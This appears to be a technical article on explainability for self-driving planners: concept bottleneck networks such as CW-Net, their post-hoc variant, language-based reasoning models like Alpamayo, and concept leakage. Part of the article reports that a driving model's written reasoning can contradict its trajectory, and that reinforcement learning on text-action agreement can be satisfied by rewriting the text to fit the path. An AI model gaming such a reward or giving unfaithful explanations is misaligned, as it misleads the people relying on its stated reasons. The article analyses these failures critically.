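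However, a model that received no camera images scored 92.92. Song and colleagues take this as proof that their models rely on shortcuts, mainly the car's current speed and recent path. It also shows that the test contains few situations where reasoning about the surroundings could help, so its scores are weak evidence about the situations that matter most.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They swapped left and right in the car's recorded past motion but did not change the images. The model's text still gave correct reasoning based on the images, for example for a left turn, while the path turned right. The text and path contradicted each other in every sample the team tested.

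### The case for language

The strongest reason to keep working on text explanations is that nobody can list every situation in advance. In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, Kannan (2026) makes this point about the rare road events that Motional, Kannan's employer, wants its cars to handle. In one of the company's examples, a car stops in a construction zone at night because a small animal is crossing ahead, though it looks as if the software can't find a way through. A fixed list of concepts covers this only if somebody thought of animals beforehand, whereas a language model can combine words it already has.

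Training can also reward agreement between text and action. NVIDIA did this with reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. A program sorts each path into simple actions such as braking gently or steering left, extracts the intended actions from the text, and compares the two. The reward is 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved agreement by 37 percent. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) takes a similar approach, using rules to check the model's structured reasoning against its final driving decision.

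There is some sign that this works. Manalu and colleagues tested the released Alpamayo-R1, which had only the imitation training, and Alpamayo-1.5, which also had reinforcement learning. Inserting a decision from another scene moved Alpamayo-R1's path 0.07 metres more than inserting a paraphrase did, and Alpamayo-1.5's path 0.48 metres more. So the later model responds more to what the text contains, although its paths matched the stated direction no more often.

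A model can earn the reward by changing the text to fit a path it would have produced anyway, and the program can't distinguish this from a path that follows the text. The program also checks only what the car does, not why. That check is feasible because NVIDIA restricted the driving decisions to a fixed list of 15, such as yielding or changing lanes, while leaving the causes open-ended.

NVIDIA uses another AI model to grade the causes given in the text from 0 to 5 by how well they match a reference explanation. The references come from people and AI models who watched the recordings, much as in 2018, but NVIDIA took more care over them. Its human annotators had to identify possible causes from the two seconds before the decision, and only then chose the decision from the footage that followed, so they couldn't cite something that hadn't happened yet. This makes the references better explanations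 of the scene, but a high grade still means that the model gave the reason an observer would give, which is the reason most likely to convince a passenger even when it is wrong.

Writing explanations may also improve the driving. On difficult scenes, a small Alpamayo-R1 trained to write them had an average path error of 0.87 metres, against 0.99 for a version trained on paths alone. But KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a far smaller model that produces a path directly from camera images, without writing text, and beats both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own driving simulator. Competitive driving therefore doesn't require written reasoning, though the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the text.

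### Motional's own dataset of reasons

Motional is also working with language. On 8 September 2026, six days after *Nature* published the CW-Net paper, Motional (2026) announced the release of nuReasoning, a dataset meant to teach driving systems "human-like reasoning and decision making". The company built it with the Mobility Lab at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had released a first part in June.

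The dataset consists of 20,000 clips of rare or difficult situations, each 20 seconds long, about 105 hours in total. According to *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an unusual object qualified a clip only if it changed how the car behaved, for instance by making it brake or change lanes. The clips include video, laser scans, maps and the positions of other road users.

Spatial annotations, at 247,000 moments, describe where things are and how they move. Other annotations, at 57,000 moments, give the driving decision and the reasons for it, and rate alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. For the construction-zone clip, for example, they explain that the car stopped for the animal, and that barriers and the animal's unpredictable movement ruled out other routes.

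Google's Gemini models drafted much of this material, and human experts checked it. Before making corrections, the experts agreed with 85 percent of the annotations about decisions and 76 percent of the annotations about alternatives.

According to Motional, the annotations let researchers understand "why specific actions were taken". Huang and colleagues more cautiously describe them as explanations of observed decisions, not "recovered driver intentions". Gemini had access to the path the car went on to take when it wrote the explanations, and the paper warns that human checking can't remove the effects of hindsight. A model trained on nuReasoning will learn good reasons for driving in a certain way, which may differ from the reasons behind its own paths.

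Huang and colleagues used the dataset to train their own driving model. Training on all three kinds of annotation raised its planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, even though it generated no text while driving. They also trained a version that wrote out its decision and reasons, then planned a path based on them. It scored 70.2 and took 1.7 seconds per scene, while one that was trained on the same kind of annotation but wrote nothing scored 70.9 and took 0.2 seconds. The faster version learned from thousands of written reasons, but it gives the people in the car no explanation.

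## How CW-Net makes concepts part of the decision

CW-Net reduces everything the planner has computed about a candidate trajectory to eight or ten named numbers rather than text. The last stage of the planner receives only those numbers when it scores the trajectory, so it can't bypass the concepts they represent, whereas Alpamayo-R1 can bypass the text it generates.

### Where the design comes from

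Koh and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" in 2020, though Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to two papers from 2009. Such a model computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept values and $f$ turns those values into the output. To identify a bird from a photograph, $g$ might estimate its wing colour and beak shape, and $f$ would then pick a species from those estimates alone. If the estimated wing colour is wrong, a person can overwrite it and see whether the predicted species changes. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *Position*, calls this a concept intervention.

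PyC Team's online guide, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describes several ways to train the two stages. Engineers can train $f$ on the true concept labels, separately from $g$. They can also train $g$ first, freeze it, and train $f$ on its estimates, or train both together, as the CW-Net team did. In joint training, the concept labels are not the only influence on the concept values, because an error in the final output can change both those values and the stage that uses them.

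Koh and colleagues built the bottleneck into a model from the start. Kenny and colleagues already had a working planner, so they drew on the post-hoc concept bottleneck from 2023.

They also drew on their own prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net), which Kenny, Tucker and Shah presented in 2023 as a way to make a trained network's decisions readable. PW-Net compares the current situation with particular examples, called prototypes, and bases the decision on how similar they are. CW-Net replaces these examples with types of situation. According to Kenny and colleagues, this makes the method more robust and shows which part of the training data is influencing the car at a given moment. The drawback, they acknowledge, is that CW-Net can attribute a stop to the scene's resemblance to training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" but can't show what the resemblance consists of. With a prototype,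 an engineer can at least compare the two scenes side by side.

### The planner before the change

The first CW-Net preprint describes the black-box planner as four functions, each with a letter.

1. The scene encoder, $H$, takes the scene context $s$ (the road users, the map, the route and the car's own motion) and compresses it into a list of numbers, $h$. The team used a network that had already learned to predict how several road users will move.
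2. The trajectory generator, $G$, proposes the candidate trajectories $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_k$. Hand-written code computes 143 of them, each the smoothest motion to some point along the route. The scene encoder's network predicts three more for the car, which makes $k=146$.
3. The scene-trajectory encoder, $E$, combines the scene with one candidate at a time and outputs another list of numbers, $z_i=E(h,\tau_i)$.
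4. The reward layer, $R$, turns that list into a single score, $r_i=R(z_i)$, which is higher the more the candidate resembles human driving.

The planner then selects the candidate with the highest score:

$$\hat\tau=\tau_{\hat i},\qquad \hat i=\arg\max_{i}\,R\bigl(E(h,\tau_i)\bigr)$$

The lists $z_i$ contain everything that $R$ uses, but none of their numbers has a name.

### Two small networks in place of one

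The team removed $R$ and put two small networks in its place. The concept classifier, $C$, turns $z_i$ into a list of concept values, $c_i$. A new reward layer, $R'$, turns those values into a score:

$$c_i=C(z_i),\qquad r'_i=R'(c_i)=R'\bigl(C(z_i)\bigr)$$

CW-Net still chooses the candidate with the highest score, now $r'_i$. $H$, $G$ and $E$ are unchanged, so it chooses among the same 146 candidates. If the car stops abruptly because the generator produced no gentler candidate, it will still do so with CW-Net, and the concept values won't reveal that cause because they explain only how the planner ranked the candidates.

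A car that runs CW-Net keeps the three frozen parts of the original model but no longer uses the original reward layer. The MIT News statement that CW-Net works "without altering the original deep learning model" is therefore true only of the frozen parts.

For each concept, $C$ produces a logit, which can be any real number, and a standard function converts it into a probability. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns a logit of 0 into 50 percent and a logit of 2 into 88 percent. For concepts that exclude one another, such as turning left, turning right and going straight, the softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 100 percent. Each candidate has its own concept probabilities, and a screen in the test car showed those of the winning candidate as the car drove.

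### An invented example

Suppose there are only three candidates and three concepts, and the reward layer is a simple weighted sum:

$$r'=-2\,(\text{approaching stopped vehicle})-0.2\,(\text{slow})-0.5\,(\text{stopped})$$

The weights are negative because experts rarely keep driving towards a stopped vehicle and don't crawl or stop without a reason. The last column of the table shows the scores after an engineer sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to 0.1 for all three candidates.

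| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Slow | Stopped | Score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.62 | −0.22 |
| Slow down | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.43 | −0.43 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.07 | −0.67 |

For "stop", the original score is $-2\times0.3-0.2\times0.1-0.5\times0.9=-1.07$, the highest of the three, so the car stops. After the change, "proceed" has the highest score and the car drives on, although nothing in the street is different. The engineer can conclude that this planner stopped because of its values for "approaching stopped vehicle". This conclusion holds even if the road ahead was empty, in which case the engineer knows to investigate those values.

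In a weighted sum, a concept can affect the choice only if its value differs between candidates. The car had stopped because the concept's value was higher for proceeding than for stopping. With the value set to 0.1 for all three candidates, the car drives on. It would also drive on if the value were 0.8 for all three, since the concept would then lower every score by the same 1.6.

In the example, the screen would show the values for the winning candidate, "stop", which are 90 percent for "stopped" and only 30 percent for "approaching stopped vehicle". It would not show the 80 percent that did most to rule out proceeding, because that value belongs to a losing candidate.

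The real $R'$ is a small neural network, so it has no fixed weight for each concept. The effect of "slow" on the score can depend on the value of "close to cyclist", for instance, so even a concept with the same value for every candidate can change which one wins. The engineer can still run the same test by altering a value and recomputing the scores. This is quick because there are so few inputs, and it is much easier than altering $z_i$, because nobody knows what a change to $z_i$ would mean.

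*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) argues that building concepts into a model isn't enough, because they are typically only correlated with the output. For example, a car might activate a "passenger pickup" concept that has no effect on what it does. The paper presents a successor design, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), trained using mediation analysis, a method from economics and epidemiology for separating the routes by which a cause produces an effect. The training aims to make each concept's contribution necessary and sufficient for the output in situations close to the present one, and independent of what the other concepts contribute. CW-Net's training has no such requirement. Its design ensures that $R'$ can use only the concepts, but doesn't establish how much any one of them mattered to a particular stop.

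### What the training rewards

Training adjusts only $C$ and $R'$ to reduce two losses at once. A loss is a number that measures error.

The concept loss compares the output of $C$ with the labels. It is a cross-entropy, which in its basic form is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. If the label is "approaching stopped vehicle" and $C$ gives that concept 80 percent, the loss is 0.22. If $C$ gives it 10 percent, the loss is 2.30. For the first of its two datasets, the team combined two kinds of question:

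$$L_{\text{concept}}=\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl(\frac{1}{M_{\text{CCE}}}\sum_{j}L_{\text{CCE}}+\frac{1}{M_{\text{BCE}}}\sum_{l}L_{\text{BCE}}\Bigr)$$

$L_{\text{CCE}}$ is the loss for the two questions with exclusive answers, steering and speed, so $M_{\text{CCE}}=2$. $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the loss for the three yes-or-no concepts, so $M_{\text{BCE}}=3$.

The trajectory loss compares CW-Net's choice with the black-box planner's. The program converts the scores $r'_i$ into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability for the trajectory the black-box planner chose. In the invented example, the original scores become 25 percent for proceeding, 31 percent for slowing down and 44 percent for stopping. The loss would be 0.82 if the black-box planner had also stopped and 1.37 if it had proceeded.

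CW-Net is trained to match what the black-box planner did, even where a human expert did something else. It therefore learns to repeat the planner's mistakes along with its good decisions. This suits its purpose, because a wrapper that drove better than the planner would be of little use for explaining the planner's odd stops.

The total loss is the average of the two:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_{\text{concept}}+L_{\text{trajectory}})$$

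Copying the planner thus has half the weight, and the concepts share the other half. In the first dataset, "approaching stopped vehicle" is one of three yes-or-no concepts that together make up half of the concept loss, so it has a twelfth of the total weight. The losses can differ in size, so these weights don't measure influence exactly, but matching any single concept's label is a small part of the training objective.

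The team also applied a focal loss, which DriveIRL uses to give hard scenes more weight. It multiplies the loss for each example by a factor such as $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. An example at 90 percent then keeps a hundredth of its loss, and one at 50 percent keeps a quarter.

### The concepts and their labels

The first preprint describes two datasets with different concepts, eight in the first and ten in the second.

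| Concept | Dataset | Situation that the label marks |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right, straight | First | The car is turning left, turning right or going straight |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | First | The car is approaching stopped vehicles |
| Close | First | The car is within 3 metres of another vehicle |
| Slow | Both | The car is driving at 1 to 2 metres per second (second dataset) |
| Stopped | Both | The car is stationary |
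| Intersection | Both | The car is at an intersection |
| Fast | Second | The car is driving faster than 2 metres per second |
| Following | Second | The car is following another vehicle |
| Pedestrian | Second | The car is close to a pedestrian |
| Bike | Second | The car is close to a cyclist |
| Stop sign | Second | The car is close to a stop sign |
| Traffic light | Second | The car is close to a traffic light |
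| Pickup/drop-off | Second | The car is in a zone where passengers get in and out |

"Close to cyclist" appears only in the second dataset, while "close to another vehicle" and "approaching stopped vehicle" appear only in the first. The road tests relied on all three concepts, so they must have used at least two separately trained classifiers, and no single display in these tests could show every concept.

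Some of the concept names are misleading without their definitions. "Fast" begins at about 7 kilometres per hour, the pace of a gentle jog. The first dataset has no "fast" concept, and Kenny and colleagues note that "slow" there means only that the car is moving. A display based on that dataset could correctly show "slow" at close to 100 percent for a car doing 50 kilometres per hour. In the second dataset, a car moving at half a metre per second does not count as stopped, slow or fast.

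The gaps in the list are more serious. The list has no concept for a traffic cone, and its "traffic light" concept doesn't distinguish red from green. A planner that stops at red and drives on at green needs the colour, but $R'$ receives only the concept values. If CW-Net copies such a planner successfully, the exact sizes of some of those values must be giving $R'$ information about the colour. This is an example of concept leakage, in which a concept's value contains information that its name doesn't describe.

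The candidates create a similar difficulty. As written, the definitions describe the recorded moment, and all 146 candidates for that moment share the same cyclist and parked cars. Yet $R'$ can rank the candidates only if their concept values differ, as they did in the invented example. The trajectory loss pushes the values apart because CW-Net could not otherwise reproduce the planner's choices. A value of 80 percent for "approaching stopped vehicle" may therefore partly reflect how bad the candidate is, as well as how likely it is that a stopped vehicle is ahead.

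### How much data

The first dataset had 500,000 examples and the second 3 million. Each example came with another 141 trajectories, which Kenny and colleagues count as between 70.5 million and 423 million pieces of training data. They don't explain in the preprint why there are 141 trajectories here but 146 candidates in the planner. MIT News, reporting on the published paper, instead gives 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

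These figures don't match, and the team may have used different data for the final version. Most likely, MIT's figure also counts each trajectory separately. At 141 trajectories per scene, 130 million examples would come from about 920,000 scenes, which is between the sizes of the two earlier datasets. The figure can hardly count separate moments if the planner still learned from the same 80 hours of recordings, because 130 million moments would mean about 450 per second, and even 3 million would mean about ten.

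The variety of situations in the dataset depends much more on the hours of driving than on the number of moments or trajectories, and 80 hours is not much. The street looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, and 141 trajectories through one scene add no new cyclists. MIT News credits the dataset's size with letting CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but in the first preprint the classifier almost never recognised a cyclist.

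The method also needs the dataset that the original planner learned from, with concept labels for every example. A program can apply definitions such as "within 3 metres of another vehicle" to a recording that already contains everyone's position, so a company like Motional can easily produce such labels. A regulator or outside researcher with only the finished planner could not build a CW-Net for it this way.

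### Whether the car still drives as well

Squeezing every decision through eight or ten numbers might be expected to harm the driving. To check, the team ran both planners in simulation on the validation part of nuPlan, Motional's planning benchmark. The simulations were closed-loop, meaning that the simulated car actually follows the planner's choices and has to deal with the consequences. The first preprint reports these results for the black-box planner:

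| Measure | Following a lane or slowing from high speed | Starting from a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, relative to the human driver | over 93% | 74% |
| Free of collisions | over 90% | 81% |
| Distance from the human's position after 5 seconds | under 1 m | 1.2 m |

Kenny and colleagues call the results competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, apart from some weakness when starting from a stop. That weakness is considerable, as nearly one in five of those starts involved a collision.

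CW-Net performed almost identically, with differences too small to matter in practice. In the preprint, the difference was less than 1 percent across all measures, and the average difference in distance from the human's path was less than 0.01, or one centimetre if the unit is metres.

Tomov describes the same result as a difference of less than 1 percent when the researchers "benchmarked CW-Net against top autonomous driving algorithms". In the preprint, the comparison behind that figure is between CW-Net and the planner it was built from. This supports the claim that adding concepts didn't measurably worsen that planner's performance, but it doesn't show that CW-Net performs within 1 percent of the best planners available.

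The distance measure also needs some caution, because a planner can stay close to a human's path without driving well, and the reverse. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested both skills on nuPlan in *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning*. One of their planners scored 86 out of 100 for predicting the human's path but only 54 for driving, while a rule-based planner scored 44 for prediction and 92 for driving. The progress and collision figures are therefore better evidence that CW-Net can drive than the distance figure is.

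nuPlan normally controls the other cars in its simulations with the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that keeps each car at a safe distance from the one in front. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) points out that these cars can't detect vehicles in the next lane, so they don't react when the planner's car tries to merge. Both versions of the planner faced the same passive traffic, so the comparison between them is fair. But the paper also found that learned planners get worse abruptly in edge cases, where rule-based planners still behave reasonably. The test is less informative about these cases because the benchmark average consists mostly of ordinary driving. Two planners can have the same average while choosing different trajectories in the few scenes where a driver would most want an explanation.

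## The study's own post-hoc version

Leaving the original planner in charge is one way to rule out such differences. In their first preprint, Kenny and colleagues describe a second design that does this, the parallel version. The black-box planner drives the car as before, while a concept classifier reads the same internal numbers and shows concepts on the screen. The classifier sends nothing back to the planner, so these concepts are a post-hoc explanation.

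### One list of numbers, two uses

In the main design, the planner's list of numbers for each candidate trajectory, $z_i$, goes only to the concept classifier. In the parallel version, it goes to two places at once:

$$r_i=R(z_i),\qquad c_i=C(z_i)$$

The original reward layer, $R$, still determines which candidate is chosen, and the concept values $c_i$ are only shown on the screen. Switching the classifier off in the middle of a drive would not change the car's path.

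| | Main design | Parallel version |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the car | A new reward layer that receives only concept values | The original reward layer, which receives all of $z_i$ |
| What the screen shows | Concept values that went into the score | Concept values computed from the same numbers as the score |
| If the classifier is wrong | The error enters the score and can change the path | The path stays the same, but people may get a false reason for it |
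| If an engineer overwrites a concept value | The scores can change, and with them the choice | Only the screen changes |

Suppose the classifier wrongly detects a stopped vehicle on an empty road. In the main design, the car may brake because of the error, and the screen then shows the actual cause of the unnecessary stop. In the parallel version, the error can't affect the planner, which is safer as long as nobody acts on what the screen shows. But the error is also harder to notice. The driving doesn't depend on the classifier, so a driving benchmark can't reveal that the classifier is bad.

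The two classifiers are also trained differently. Half of the main design's training objective is to copy the black-box planner's choices, which can cause concept leakage by adding extra information to the concept values. That half can't train a parallel classifier, because no choice depends on its output. A classifier trained only on the labels should be less prone to leakage, so it might describe the street more accurately than the main design's classifier but explain the decision less well. This is a guess, because the preprint gives no separate accuracy scores for the parallel version.

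In one respect, the parallel version is closer to what a company might want to know. The main design explains the choices of CW-Net, which is only a close copy of the black-box planner. If a company tested its cars with CW-Net and then removed it before putting them into service, its engineers would have studied the copy, whereas the parallel version would let them observe the planner that will drive the cars in service.

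### "May be less faithful"

The parallel version doesn't change how the car drives, so a company that has already tested its planner can add the display without having to show again that the car is safe. Kenny and colleagues also defend this version by citing "ample evidence" that post-hoc explanations are often faithful. But they admit that this version "may be less faithful" than the main one.

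Some of that evidence may be weaker than it looks. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) examines methods that look for concepts in a finished network without using labels. Researchers often test such methods by training a second model, called a surrogate, to reconstruct the network's output from the concepts. If it succeeds, they count the explanation as faithful. The paper argues that overly complex surrogates can make an explanation seem more faithful than it is. Replacing the concepts with random ones should lower the faithfulness score, but earlier surrogates failed this check. The paper proposes a simple linear surrogate instead.

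CW-Net's concepts come with labels, so these findings don't transfer directly, but an engineer could run a similar check on the parallel version. The engineer would fit a weighted sum of the concept values to the black-box planner's scores for all 146 candidates, then repeat the fit with concept values from a classifier trained on shuffled labels. If the real concepts predicted the scores no better than the shuffled ones, the display would have little to do with the decision. If they did much better, the engineer would know that the concepts correlate with the scores, but not that the planner uses them.

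High accuracy in recognising concepts wouldn't settle this either. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* measures what fraction of a model's effect on its output runs through the concepts. On a set of bird photographs, the figure was 91.3 percent for CCW-Net and 41.6 percent for an ordinary concept bottleneck, although the two recognised the concepts about equally well. For the parallel version, the fraction running through the displayed values would be zero by construction, even if the classifier read exactly the information that the reward layer uses. A fair test of this version has to check whether the two use the same information.

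### How a correct reading can miss the reason

The planner's internal numbers probably contain a lot of information that its reward layer doesn't use. The scene encoder had learned to predict how road users move, so it probably recorded where they all are, even when their positions don't affect the score. A classifier can detect any of this information. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues criticise many post-hoc methods for assuming that a network's concepts match human expectations. A similar objection applies to the parallel version, because people chose the list of concepts, and a classifier that recognises one of them shows only that the information is present, not that the reward layer uses it.

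For example, suppose a planner's $z$ contains two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $a$, measures how near the closest vehicle is, and the second, $b$, measures how narrow the gap ahead is. The reward layer never uses $a$. It gives stopping a score of 0 and proceeding a score of $1-2b$, so the car stops whenever $b$ is above 0.5. The classifier computes "close to another vehicle" by applying the sigmoid function to $6a-3$, and never uses $b$.

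| Situation | $a$ | $b$ | "Close" on the screen | Score for proceeding | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a row of parked vehicles | 0.9 | 0.8 | 92% | −0.6 | Stops |
| After the driver steers away from the row | 0.2 | 0.3 | 14% | 0.4 | Proceeds |
| Back at the start, with only the nearest vehicle gone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14% | −0.6 | Stops |

Steering away lowers the reading and lets the car proceed, as it would if closeness had caused the stop. Only the last row distinguishes the two explanations. In that row, the vehicle alongside the car is gone but the others still narrow the gap ahead, so the reading falls and the car doesn't move.

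### The parked cars

The first preprint reports a real case that resembles the first two rows. According to a footnote, the team used the parallel version in this case. The test car kept stopping before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed "close to another vehicle", and there were parked vehicles nearby. When the driver moved the car away from them, the reading fell and the car drove on.

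This is a success for a post-hoc explanation. The driver had a wrong or at least incomplete idea of the car, the display suggested another, and a physical test supported it. The driver also learned a usable lesson, to give parked vehicles more room. That advice works even if the planner was reacting to the narrow gap, as long as parked vehicles and narrow gaps usually occur together.

If the gap was the cause, the explanation "it stops near parked cars" could mislead a driver, because the car might also stop between two walls with no vehicle in sight. An engineer would be worse off, because fixing a planner that keeps too far from vehicles is different from fixing one that misjudges gaps.

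Moving the car changed other things too. The planner builds its candidate trajectories from the car's current position, so a better one may have become available. The planner also receives the car's recent motion, which the driver had changed by moving it. If the car was already rolling when the planner resumed control, that alone could have helped, since this planner was weak at starting from a stop. A safety rule outside the planner might also have held the car back near the parked vehicles, in which case the display would have been right about the parked vehicles but wrong to attribute the problem to the planner.

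The display also could not show whether the zone or the parked vehicles were the cause. The two concepts belong to different datasets, so a classifier that could display "close to another vehicle" could not have displayed the zone even if the zone had been the cause. The zone's absence from the screen was therefore no evidence against the driver's original idea. The evidence against it was that the car drove on after the move, which is good evidence only if the zone still lay ahead in the same way.

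"Close to another vehicle" was also an unreliable concept. Kenny and colleagues note that their classifier was biased towards it, and report a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 0.81. Only one in ten of the examples it marked as close had that label, though it found 81 percent of the examples that did. It therefore reported closeness about eight times as often as the label occurred (0.81 / 0.10). If the parallel classifier had the same bias, a high reading at one stop meant little. The fall in the reading is more informative, because a classifier that always reported "close" would not have reacted when the car moved away.

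Better tests were possible. The driver could have returned the car to its first position to see whether the reading rose and the car stopped again. The team could have left the car where it was and moved the parked vehicles one at a time. In the traffic cone case that Tomov describes, the researchers ran a test more like these when they removed the cone the driver suspected. The car still stopped, which ruled out the cone as the whole explanation.

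An engineer with the recording could also delete a parked vehicle from the planner's input and recompute the scores, or remove from $z_i$ the information the classifier uses to detect closeness. If the black-box planner still chose to stop without that information, it had probably not relied on it. The engineer would need to compare the result with the effects of random changes to $z_i$ of the same size, because a large enough change can alter the planner's choice regardless of what information it removes.

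The driver in this case had time to experiment, because the car kept stopping in the same place. The vehicles were parked, so a wrong hypothesis carried little risk. This weakens the argument that a person at the wheel must trust the display, at least for stops that recur at low speed. Experimenting doesn't help with a sudden failure in traffic. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) also points out that the project as a whole has yet to demonstrate that its explanations arrive early enough for people to intervene reliably.

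### After the first preprint

The November 2024 text includes both the parked-cars case, which online participants also rated, and the parallel version. The public accounts of the *Nature* paper mention neither. Tomov describes the cone and cyclist cases, MIT News describes only the cyclist case, and both describe the main design. The Rundown AI refers to CW-Net's "principal architecture", which may imply that the published paper still has a second one, but this is weak evidence.

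The omission affects how people read the publicity. Tomov's contrast with guesses made after the fact is fair for the main design, but it would be wrong about the parked cars in the 2024 preprint, where the planner made its choice without the displayed concepts.

### No test of one design against the other

The study doesn't compare the two designs on the same events. The parked-cars case used the parallel version, so it can't show what the main design would have displayed at that stop. Comparing it with the cyclist case wouldn't be fair either, because that case involved a different hazard and a different list of concepts. The road tests therefore provide no evidence that built-in concepts gave the driver better explanations than post-hoc ones would have. The preference for the main design is based on the argument about how it works.

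Such a comparison looks feasible because both designs start from the same frozen parts of the planner. An engineer could run both on recordings of the same stops and note which concepts each displayed. For each stop, the engineer would then change the scene based on the concepts in each display, for example by removing the parked vehicles, and check whether the planner behind that display now drove on. A separate test could randomly assign drivers to one of the two displays and ask them to predict the car's next move.

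Stops where CW-Net and the black-box planner choose different trajectories in the same scene would be the most interesting and the hardest to compare, because the two displays would be explaining different decisions and both could be right. An experimenter would have to analyse those scenes separately. Leaving them out would hide one of the drawbacks of the main design, that the car may no longer do what the original planner would have done.

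## What causal faithfulness guarantees

Kenny and his co-authors prefer the main design because it makes the explanations causally faithful, meaning that an explanation consists of the only values the final decision stage receives. CW-Net meets this definition. MIT News draws a broader conclusion, that CW-Net "ensures the concepts faithfully explain the vehicle's actions". Getting from the definition to that conclusion takes four steps:

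1. The final stage receives only concept values.
2. Any difference in its choice must therefore come through those values.
3. Each value carries the meaning of its name and nothing more.
4. The named concepts on the screen are therefore the reasons for the choice.

The network's architecture guarantees the first two steps. The third depends on what the concept classifier learned in training, and the fourth also depends on how much of the calculation people can see.

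### What the wiring guarantees

If two streets produce the same candidate trajectories with the same concept values, CW-Net makes the same choice in both, however different the streets are. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* puts this in the terms of mediation analysis:

$$\text{TE}=\text{DE}+\sum_j \text{IE}_j+\text{IE}_\mu$$

Here TE is the total effect of the input on the output, $\text{IE}_j$ is the part that passes through concept $j$, and $\text{IE}_\mu$ is a remainder for interactions between concepts. DE is the direct effect, which bypasses the concepts and is zero in a model structured like CW-Net.

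Experiments on the concepts are therefore unusually free of confounding. A medical researcher testing whether exercise lowers blood pressure through weight loss has to account for diet, which affects both weight and blood pressure. An engineer who changes a concept value in CW-Net doesn't have to account for a third factor, because the reward layer, $R'$, has no other input through which one could act. This holds even in heavy rain, on unfamiliar streets and when the classifier is wrong.

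The guarantee covers only the planner's choice, so Tomov's statement, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", doesn't hold when another system brakes. In the cyclist test, described in the same article, a backup safety system applied the brakes without any concept triggering it.

Causal faithfulness is also less unusual than it sounds. In the black-box planner, the original reward layer received only the list of numbers $z_i$, so a screen showing those numbers would meet the definition, though nobody could use it. The definition also doesn't cover the concept names, which are what make CW-Net's explanations useful. If an engineer swapped the names "pedestrian" and "stop sign" on CW-Net's screen, $R'$ would still receive the same values and the definition would still hold, but the explanation would be wrong.

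### When a value carries more than its name

Suppose a planner has one concept, "traffic light", which should be near 1 whenever a light is close, whatever its colour. The classifier has learned to give green lights 0.98 and red lights 0.90. The reward layer scores stopping at 0 and proceeding at $100(c-0.94)$, where $c$ is the concept value.

| Situation | "Traffic light" | Score for proceeding | What the car does |
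|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | 0.98 | 4 | Proceeds |
| Red light | 0.90 | −4 | Stops |
| Red light, after an engineer sets the value to 1 | 1.00 | 6 | Proceeds |

Both of the classifier's readings are correct, and a passenger would take "traffic light" at 98 percent and at 90 percent to mean the same thing. But because of concept leakage, the car is responding to the light's colour. This matters to an engineer because, as the last row shows, changing the value from 0.90 to 1 sends the car through a red light, when it should only raise the planner's estimate that a light is present.

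Joint training rewards this arrangement. If the classifier gave every light 0.98, its average concept loss would be 0.02, but the reward layer couldn't distinguish red from green. If the two colours were equally common, the trajectory loss would be 0.69, no better than chance. Slightly lowering the value for red keeps the classification correct and lets the reward layer distinguish the colours, which raises the concept loss to 0.06 but cuts the trajectory loss to 0.02.

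*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and defines it as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $C_i$ is the true label, $\hat C_i$ is the model's value for it and $Y$ is the correct output. In the example, the label reveals nothing about whether to stop, because it is 1 in both cases, while the value reveals the answer completely, which is one bit of information. The paper also describes inter-concept leakage, where the value of one concept contains extra information about another. For instance, "stop sign" might rise from 0.02 to 0.05 whenever a pedestrian is near. Anyone reading the screen would dismiss both numbers as "no stop sign", but a reward layer could use the difference.

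Extra information doesn't always mislead people. If "close to cyclist" rises from 0.8 to 0.95 as the cyclist gets nearer, the value contains more information than a yes-or-no label, but a driver would probably interpret the rise correctly. The extra information is harmful when the value changes for a reason the concept's name wouldn't suggest.

### How researchers detected it

The clearest sign of leakage is a model that performs better than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as

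$$\Lambda=\max(\text{ACC}_f-\text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\,0)$$

where $\text{ACC}_f$ is the model's accuracy and $\text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach from the true concept labels. In the traffic light example, the labels allow 50 percent and the planner reaches 100, so $\Lambda$ is 0.5. The paper notes that real concept bottleneck models sometimes exceed this limit, and that correcting their concepts by hand can then make them less accurate. The correction supplies exactly the information in the concept's name and erases whatever else the value contained.

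*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites two descriptions of the problem from 2021, one by Mahinpei and colleagues and one by Margeloiu and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it "the most fundamental drawback" of models that learn concepts from labels.

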